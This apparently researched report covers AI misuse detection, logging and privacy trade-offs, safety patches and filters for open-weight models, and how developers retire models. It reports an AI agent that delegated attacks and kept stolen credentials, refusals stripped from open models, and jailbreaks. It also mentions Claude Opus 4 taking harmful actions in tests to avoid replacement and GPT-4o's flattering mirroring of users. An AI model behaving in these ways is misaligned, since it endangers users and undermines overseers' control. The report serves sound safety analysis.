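Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

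These figures count only the misuse that Anthropic found. The 832 bans would imply about 920 malicious cyber accounts if Anthropic caught 90% of them, but about 8,300 if it caught 10%. A rise in bans could therefore mean more attacks or better detection. The share involving malware may also be too high, because malware is easier to recognise than a question about network settings that any administrator might ask. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic chose the case studies as the most notable examples, so they are even less representative.

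Only one case in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This could mean that the stricter safeguards on those models work. But Fable 5 was suspended in June, so Anthropic had only about two months of public use to examine.

A developer could estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses by paying testers to run realistic misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts. It could then publish the share of those campaigns that its monitoring caught.

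### Customers who were promised no logs

Many businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers once the model has responded. Even then, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

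When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days of data retention, even from customers who had retention switched off. This was technically simple to enforce, since the API returns an error if retention is off. Anthropic left the terms for its older models unchanged, so the new rule applied only to a new product that customers could decline.

Even so, many customers could not accept the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Some companies also face strict rules on who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

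CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and other privacy rules. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since the law allows companies to store personal data for a specific purpose if they have a legal basis and keep it no longer than necessary. But a company must be able to justify the storage, which is harder when the data concerns its clients or patients.

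A single retention rule needs different settings and contracts on different cloud platforms, because the same company doesn't always process the data and keep the logs. The cloud company does both on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, but Anthropic does both on Claude Platform on AWS, which also involves Amazon.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's solution, announced on 1 September, is to let customers hold the logs. It designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The system was in public beta by late November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It works like this:

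1. Conversations go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.
3. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. It contains none of the original requests or answers.
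4. The customer's staff investigate and decide what to do.

On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the automated systems. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but customers pay for the storage.

| | Standard retention | Zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where conversations are stored** | With Anthropic or its cloud partner, for 30 days | Nowhere after the answer, with exceptions such as flagged content | In the customer's cloud account |
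| **Can monitoring connect separate requests?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Who reviews suspicious patterns** | Approved reviewers | Nobody, since there is no stored history to search | The customer's staff |
| **Access to Anthropic's strongest public models** | Yes | Only with Anthropic's permission | Yes, for eligible organisations |

This arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim, for example when someone steals its credentials or an agent breaks into one of its databases. It is much weaker if the customer's own management is responsible, because the warning goes to the people behind the misuse. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

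Anthropic also learns less from what the system finds, because it can't read the conversations or use them to train better classifiers. Customers have to do more of the work. They must find staff to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a small company may not. Anthropic promises detection across accounts but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the system can link the parts of an attack spread across several customers, each with its own storage and keys.

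Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while they waited. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that real-time classifiers and the usage policy still applied. But for these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary for models this capable.

OpenAI is trying to solve the same problem with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This could let OpenAI respond even when the customer is the one misusing the model. But OpenAI had not published the technical details at the time of the preview, so outsiders could not check its claim that no employee would read the conversations.

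### The case against keeping conversations

Popular AI (2026) objects in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud still leaves a copy. Thieves can steal a stored copy, and a court can demand it. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

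People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and relationships. If they think a stranger might read these conversations, they may stop asking for help. Ordinary users have the least choice, because zero data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are for organisations. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* states that, to prevent misuse, the company may monitor anything European users submit.

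Most people whose conversations get flagged may have done nothing wrong. The classifier in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, raised more than 100 false alarms for every harmful request it caught. With monitoring, each false alarm could lead a reviewer to read a private conversation and the company to keep it for years.

A monitoring system can also be used for something other than its original purpose. Software that searches conversations for signs of weapons development could search for political dissent if its instructions were changed, and a government could order that change. Careful criminals can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own machines, so the people being monitored are mostly honest users.

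These are strong reasons not to store every conversation indefinitely. They are weaker reasons not to store conversations briefly for the most capable hosted models, which can give attackers help that open-weight models can't yet match. The 832 banned accounts also show that some attackers are careless. But in explaining its rule, Anthropic does not say how many operations it would have missed without stored conversations, or give evidence that 30 days works much better than seven. Customers need that information to judge whether the loss of privacy is justified.

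### What is left without logs

Download counts are the easiest evidence for the developer of an open-weight model to get, but they don't show what people do with the model. They are more informative when a derivative model has an obvious purpose. In a 2025 study cited by Casper and colleagues, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 publicly available image-model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, mostly women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Such a search misses variants that people share privately or label misleadingly.

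If the label is missing or false, researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights that it was derived from another model. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves much of the parent's structure in place, whereas models trained from separate random starting points have unrelated structures. Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin.

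Checking a whole public hub is much harder, because comparing 10,000 models with one another would take about 50 million tests, and Hugging Face has far more models than that. Casper and colleagues add that current methods work poorly on merged models and on models trained on another model's answers. People can also deliberately disguise a model's origin. AISI still considers these techniques useful, just as fingerprinting helps criminal investigations even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

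Outsiders can also test which model an online service is running, without seeing its weights. They send the same prompts to the service and to a known copy of the model, then check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the original weights. A difference might come from compression, fine-tuning or a substituted model. The test can help a developer find services that have altered its model, but it can't identify the people misusing those services.

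Companies that host open-weight models, or pass requests to hosts, have better information about use. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of 100 trillion tokens and found that role-play accounted for about half of open-weight model use. But the records cover only people who chose OpenRouter, and someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid any host that keeps logs.

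Sometimes misuse is discovered only after it has caused harm. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and produce images offline, where nobody could detect them. Incident reports like this can show that a problem exists, but they rarely identify the user or the exact version of the model.

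### What the EU expects after release

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to keep assessing them after release. According to Uuk, the European AI Office said at a July 2026 meeting that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, because real use can reveal behaviour that tests before release missed.

Publishing the weights does not remove this duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's documentation rules exempt free, open-source models only if they pose no "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if they publish the weights.

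An open-weight developer could still comply, because the code does not require logs from every copy. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering ways to report incidents, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A developer that also hosts the model itself could analyse conversations on its own service and ask other large hosts for summary statistics. It could also search Hugging Face regularly for derivatives that remove safeguards, and offer the model through an API for a few months before publishing the weights.

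Few developers have reported much monitoring of misuse after release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models released in 2025 and found no mention of tracing methods or staged release, although some developers may have used them without reporting it. Even a developer that monitored carefully would get a biased picture, because users of its hosted service have accepted logging, while people with the most to hide can run the weights privately. The developer's risk assessment would have to assume that some misuse goes undetected.

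## Can an open-weight model be made safer after people have downloaded it?

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can make it safer, but the developer can't do it for them. The developer or a third party can offer a corrected version of the whole model, a small patch file to use with the old weights, a repair for fine-tuned copies that have lost their refusals, or a separate filter model. These fixes can reduce accidental harm, but they don't stop people who run their own copy to get harmful answers.

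### Losing refusals by accident

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so many honest deployers have a reason to want their models repaired. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes early experiments in which training on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat.

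A company may not notice this. If it trains a model to answer questions about invoices, it will probably test it on invoices, and the model may do well on those while answering requests it used to refuse. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating how far fine-tuning can safely move the weights and staying within that limit, but this doesn't help copies that people have already fine-tuned.

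In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared 11 modified models from Hugging Face with the two small models they were based on, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Eight of the 11 had become worse at resisting harmful requests. One of them, Sushi-Coder, lost 13.5 points on a 100-point scale.

We can't conclude from this that three quarters of all fine-tuned models are less safe, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented copies and included some that people had deliberately made less safe. The damage also took different forms. On average, the Qwen copies resisted harmful requests about as well as the original but were much more likely to refuse harmless ones.

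### Publishing a corrected version

AISI suggests that publishing a safer replacement can make a harmful model obsolete sooner. This probably works best if the replacement is also more capable, since people then have a reason to switch even if they don't care about safety.

Downloading the new version is easier than putting it into use. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 13 GB, which takes 19 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection. A company then has to redo any fine-tuning and check that its product still works. Some companies will decide that the improvement isn't worth the trouble.

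### A patch file for the old weights

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the correction much smaller. Their "policy patch" leaves the old weights unchanged and adds something to the start of every prompt.

Before a model processes a piece of text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers. The patch consists of 50 more such lists, which the user's software places before the real prompt. They work somewhat like a system prompt, but they don't have to correspond to actual words, so training can adjust them freely. Arif and colleagues made the patch in four steps:

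1. They chose a safer model to learn from. They needed only its answers, so it could belong to another family or be available only through an API.
2. They started with the numbers for a short written instruction to give safe responses, then trained the patch until the old model's answers resembled the safer model's.
3. They paired safe answers from the safer model with bad answers from the old one, and dropped pairs in which the difference was small or the "safe" answer was still harmful.
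4. They trained the patch further on these pairs, so that the old model became more likely to give the safe answer and less likely to give the bad one.

For Llama 2 7B, the patch adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's parameters. The file is 4.71 MB and downloads in under a second. Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of graphics processor time, compared with about 96 hours for the safer model it learned from.

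In the first test, models completed sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic language. The table shows the share of these openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in five attempts, along with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | Toxic, before patch | Toxic, after patch | MMLU, before patch | MMLU, after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
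| Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya 23 8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Telling Llama 2 to "generate safe responses" only reduced the toxic share to 83.1%, so the training made a large difference. The patch had little effect on the Llama models' knowledge, but Aya 23 lost 5.4 points, and its computer security score fell from 66% to 52%.

A second test is closer to the problem of lost refusals. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions, after which the models gave harmful answers to 68% to 70% of 320 dangerous requests. With a patch, the models gave no harmful answers to these requests. The patches also stopped three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked before, although the researchers allowed one of them, which rewrites a prompt after each failure, only five tries per request.

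The score of zero is less impressive than it looks, because a model that refused everything would also get it, and Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. They also used the same filter, Llama Guard 3, to choose the training examples and to judge the results, so the patch may be fitted to that filter in particular.

Policy patches are also harder to combine than software patches. In a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B, with 25 attempts per prompt, a patch against toxicity reduced the toxic share from 100% to 43%. When the researchers averaged it with a patch against gender bias, the share returned to 100%. Their best method was to keep training the first patch on the second problem while repeating some of the old examples, but the share still rose to 58%, and then to 85% after they added a third problem. A developer that finds a new fault every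 month would therefore have to retest every earlier fix, and might soon do better to release a new model.

### Repairing fine-tuned copies

Arif and colleagues trained a separate patch for each model. That would be impractical for the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, so Han and Takahashi designed a repair that they can make once and use on many copies. It needs the original model, with its refusals intact, and fits only copies of that model. It works like this:

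1. They give the original model harmful and harmless prompts and record its activations. The average difference between the two groups is a "safety direction", a pattern that tends to be stronger when the model is dealing with a harmful request.
2. They calculate a small change to the weights that strengthens this pattern, by 20% in the smaller models. If part of the model produces a signal of 5 in the safety direction, it produces 6 after the change.
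3. The deployer adds the change to a fine-tuned copy. This requires no training, and the deployer can remove the change if it causes problems.

Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. But the repair amplifies a signal, so it can't do much for a copy in which fine-tuning has nearly erased that signal.

The next table shows average changes in scores out of 100, where higher is always better. "Fine-tuning" is the change from the original to the modified copies, and "repair" is the further change when Han and Takahashi applied the main version of their adapter.

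| | Llama copies: fine-tuning | Llama copies: repair | Qwen copies: fine-tuning | Qwen copies: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resisting harmful requests** | −4.9 | +8.5 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| **Resisting cyber misuse** | −4.8 | +2.9 | −2.3 | +9.0 |
| **Answering harmless requests** | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.1 | −1.9 |
| **Knowledge and reasoning** | −9.5 | 0.0 | −9.2 | +0.7 |
| **Average of all four** | −4.2 | +2.3 | −7.7 | +2.8 |

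On the Llama copies, the repair more than restored resistance to harmful requests and recovered about 55% of the overall loss. The Llama averages include the model from before instruction tuning. Without it, the average loss of resistance to harmful requests would be 3.1 points rather than 4.9. On the Qwen copies, the main problem was excessive refusal, and the repair made this slightly worse. A deployer should therefore find out what is wrong with its copy before installing a repair.

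There were also some failures that don't show up in the averages. Three of the Llama copies got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. On copies of a much larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, resistance to harmful requests improved by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 points.

Even a successfully repaired model still gives many harmful answers. The repaired Llama copies scored 59.3 for resisting harmful requests, meaning about 41% of attempts still worked on average. The original model scored 55.8, so restoring a copy to its original condition would not have made it very safe either.

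The measurements are also rough. Three AI judges rated each answer, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. For the small models, the measured gain in resisting harmful requests could become a loss if the ratings came from one judge instead of the majority. The prompts used to find the safety direction came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the repair might do worse on unfamiliar requests.

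On the same Llama copies, an older repair called SafetyLock improved resistance to harmful requests by 5.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 13.8. RESTA, another older repair, improved both scores, by 5.9 and 1.6 points, and matched the new adapter's overall gain of 2.3. A deployer that mainly worries about annoying customers by refusing harmless requests might prefer RESTA.

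Han and Takahashi tested only fixed lists of prompts. They did not test automated attacks such as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which keep changing a prompt until the model complies, or attackers with access to the weights. They also warn that their files could help someone weaken a model's refusals, so they plan to review the risk of misuse before releasing them. This is a reasonable precaution, but if few people can get the files, few copies of the model will be repaired.

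### Adding a separate filter

Deployers can also run their own safety classifier, like those on hosted services. It reads only text, so it works with any model, no matter how much its weights have changed. AISI considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies building products.

Meta's Llama Guard sorts text into built-in categories of harm and, according to *TRACE* (2026), doesn't let users define their own. Changing what such a filter looks for usually means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a more flexible filter. The deployer gives it a written policy along with the text to check, and it assesses whether the text breaks the policy and explains why. A pharmacy that found its chatbot recommending doses for children could add a rule against this to the policy and start using it the same day.

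Despite this flexibility, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it can be slow and expensive to run. The larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI uses small classifiers in its own services to select text for closer review, and a deployer could do the same.

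Filters vary widely in quality, and the newest one from a well-known company is not necessarily an improvement. In tests reported in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught only 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful answers. On a measure that combines missed harm and false positives in answers, it scored 64 out of 100, slightly below the older Llama Guard 3. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 79 at its strict setting, though it has a twentieth as many parameters as Llama Guard 4.

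Results also depend on the subject. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions. But Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems from 17 developers. The best caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, and specialised filters did as well as the best general-purpose models while typically running about five times faster. However, the test left out borderline cases. General-purpose models were usually better at spotting jailbreaks, so a company with a public chatbot may need a slower and more expensive filter than a company whose chatbot serves only its own staff.

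### Installation is voluntary

Suppose copies of a model outside the developer's control give 1,000 harmful answers a month. Of these, 600 are accidents in honest deployers' products, and 400 go to people who run their own copy for a harmful purpose. The developer releases a patch, and 90% of the honest deployers install it, but none of the deliberate misusers do.

If the patch works perfectly and the accidents are spread evenly among the honest deployers, accidental harm falls by 90%, from 600 answers to 60. Deliberate misuse stays at 400, so the total falls to 460. If the patch prevents only 80% of harmful answers, which is about the reduction in toxic results for Llama 2 7B, accidental harm falls by 72%, to 168. If 900 of the original 1,000 answers had gone to deliberate misusers, even a perfect patch would reduce the total by only 9%.

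The patch does stop some deliberate misuse by people using someone else's copy of the model. A person trying to jailbreak a shop's chatbot, for example, has to get past whatever safeguards the shop has installed. But if those safeguards hold, that person can download the model instead.

People who run their own copy can also remove the refusals it came with. In May 2026, the *Financial Times* did this to one of Meta's Llama models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Neither Google nor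 the person close to Meta offered a remedy for copies that people already have.

The problem extends beyond those two companies. Researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Ordinary software has a better record of getting fixes to users because phones and web browsers can install updates automatically. A file of weights can't do this by itself, but the program that runs it could check for patches and install them by default. Many people would probably leave that setting on. Companies that chose an open-weight model because its behaviour wouldn't change might turn it off, and would need a way to test each patch before installing it.

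Automatic installation still wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse. People usually want security updates because the updates protect them from attackers. A patch that restores refusals is meant to protect others, so someone who plans to misuse the model has a reason to avoid it, and can do so by blocking the update or keeping an old copy offline.

The most promising way to install these fixes is through hosting companies, because a few of them could protect many users by adding a filter or replacing an old version. The developer would have to persuade perhaps a few dozen companies rather than everyone who has downloaded the model.

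## What happens when a model is withdrawn?

A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one. Even withdrawing a hosted model can take a long time if customers object. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but businesses can use two versions of it through the API until January 2027.

### How developers retire hosted models

Developers call a planned retirement a deprecation. They announce a shutdown date, recommend a replacement and give customers time to test it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image generators, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It gave customers 61 days' notice before retiring Claude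 Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026.

Pinning a snapshot protects a customer from updates but not from retirement. After the shutdown date, software that requests the old snapshot gets an error message. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the private variants that customers made by fine-tuning it.

Some customers can keep using a model after it is withdrawn. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to run a model past its shutdown date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model can disappear from one service and remain on another. This can confuse customers. When OpenAI was retiring several models in early 2026, Patel (2026) asked in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* whether the change also applied to Microsoft's cloud, and needed to know "before my prod goes down".

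### GPT-4o's first removal

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time, and existing conversations opened in GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ordinary users had no notice period, although businesses could still use the old models through the API.

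Users protested immediately. The next day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it.

Some users had lost a work tool and others something closer to a friend. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the campaign. About 13% described relying on the model for work and 27% an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called GPT-4o a business partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages describe campaigners rather than typical users.

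### The safety case against keeping it

Users' attachment to GPT-4o was also the main safety concern. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. The model became good at mirroring and encouraging people, which some found comforting. A marketer in Arizona credits it with talking him out of suicide. But doctors linked it to psychotic delusions, and by early 2026 OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

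The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said that most involved GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems, because the model was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year. It would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no more harmful than other models.

OpenAI tried a safeguard before withdrawing GPT-4o. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Campaigners objected that they were no longer getting the model they had selected. Anthropic later used the same fallback method for Fable 5.

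On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models now had more of the warmth users wanted and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention safety, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

The 0.1% figure is low partly because OpenAI let only paying users select GPT-4o, and made them find it in a submenu for every new chat. The share of paying users who chose GPT-4o would have been a better measure of demand. The Journal estimated that even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

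### Seventeen months from first removal to last shutdown

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Business and education customers could keep it in their Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign to save GPT-4o, gives 23 October as the shutdown date for the oldest API snapshot.

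| Where people used GPT-4o | End of access | Time since first removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
| The API's undated "latest" version | 17 February 2026 | 6 months |
| Custom GPTs for business and education | 3 April 2026 | 8 months |
| The API snapshot from May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 14 months |
| The API snapshots from August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 17 months |

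OpenAI had said it would give "plenty of notice", but most ChatGPT users got 15 days. It announced the January API shutdown on 14 October, giving API customers three months' notice instead of the six its current policy promises. The company gives no reason for the shorter notice, which also applies to GPT-4.1.

The undated version in the table always pointed to a recent version of the ChatGPT model. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to offer the model's recent improvements as a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it never did. The latest dated snapshot is from November 2024. People who preferred the 2025 version therefore lost it in February, even if they were willing to pay for the API.

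A developer may hesitate to withdraw a model even when it can do so immediately. In October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users, but OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for more than three months afterward. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, argues that the company should have acted faster. But Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who uses the model, warned that removing it could itself lead to suicides. OpenAI has not published figures on how many people the model harmed or helped during the delay.

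Removing GPT-4o without notice in August 2025 probably prolonged its use. OpenAI had to bring the model back within days, and set no end date. Closing it to new users and giving existing ones a few months to leave might have ended access sooner and caused less distress. This reasoning applies to gradual harms like emotional dependence. When the danger is more immediate, a developer can skip the notice, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

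In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under an open licence. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its safety report. Those ratings don't cover emotional dependence, the subject of the lawsuits. Publishing the weights would also make any later withdrawal ineffective, and people running their own copies would not have the system that moves sensitive conversations to another model. The coalition's more modest request, a promise not to delete the weights, would avoid both problems. OpenAI had not replied by October, QbitAI (量子位) reported.

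### Preserving retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a model costs little compared with serving it, because serving requires the company to reserve processors for each model. Anthropic says the cost of serving rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers.

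Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back or study it later. The company also gives two less common reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid replacement when it had no other options, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. It also thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative reason. Anthropic therefore interviews a model about its development and use before retiring it, and keeps the transcript.

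Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of its chat app can still use the model and others can request API access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. After a retirement interview with the model, Anthropic also gave it a blog. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

Anthropic could still add its text watermark to Opus 3 during 2026, after officially retiring the model. However, the company has to protect the stored weights from leaks.

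### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta had never offered its first LLaMA model for general download, so when the weights leaked, the company had no public page to close. It sent takedown notices to websites where others had posted copies or download tools. A website can comply by deleting a file, but file-sharing networks have no central copy to delete, because users' computers pass pieces of the file directly to each other.

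Stanford researchers also built a chatbot called Alpaca on LLaMA in March 2023, and many other derivatives followed. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for public download. This probably reduced interest in the leaked version more than the notices did, because most people could now get a better model legally.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster, a few hours after its researchers published it in mid-April 2024, but still too late. In a post quoted by Android Authority, the researchers apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. An employee said in a news report quoted by Slashdot that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board normally has to approve every model before publication.

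One person with a fast connection can defeat a withdrawal by downloading the model before it is removed and reposting it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites from which Microsoft had removed it. The largest version was a fine-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters and takes up about 282 GB at two bytes per parameter. Downloading it would take more than six hours on a 100-megabit home connection, but less than four minutes on a 10-gigabit connection in a data centre.

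Microsoft withdrew the model because a test was missing, not because it had found a particular danger, so people who shared copies may have seen little reason to stop sharing them. The hosting company OctoAI, which had already put the model on its service, published its own toxicity test results and still invited people to try the model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024

Runway, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face after almost two years. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that the model's training data included child sexual abuse images. His investigation, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), compared the data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches in LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5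 billion captioned images.

The organisation behind LAION-5B later released a cleaned-up version of the dataset. The new version helps developers of future models but doesn't change the weights of models trained on the old data. Thiel therefore wanted distributors to withdraw those models too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

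Runway took the model down in late August 2024, about eight months after Thiel's report, and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) thought their questions to the companies had prompted the removal. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

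Civitai, another platform for sharing image models, kept offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives after the withdrawal, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also reappeared on Hugging Face itself. The page for one copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that the copy has no connection with Runway.

Another page, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to a copy with the same hash as the original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a platform could use it to find and block identical copies. But the archive also links to a version that stores the weights less precisely. This version works nearly the same way but has a different hash, so blocking the original's hash would not block it.

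| Model | Time on official public pages | What the developer or websites removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None, since Meta gave it only to approved researchers | Some copies and download tools on websites | Copies on file-sharing networks, and derivatives |
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Microsoft's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | Copies on the same two sites and at least one commercial host |
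| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Almost two years | Runway's page on Hugging Face | Copies on Hugging Face and Civitai, and hundreds of derivatives |

### Does a takedown achieve anything?

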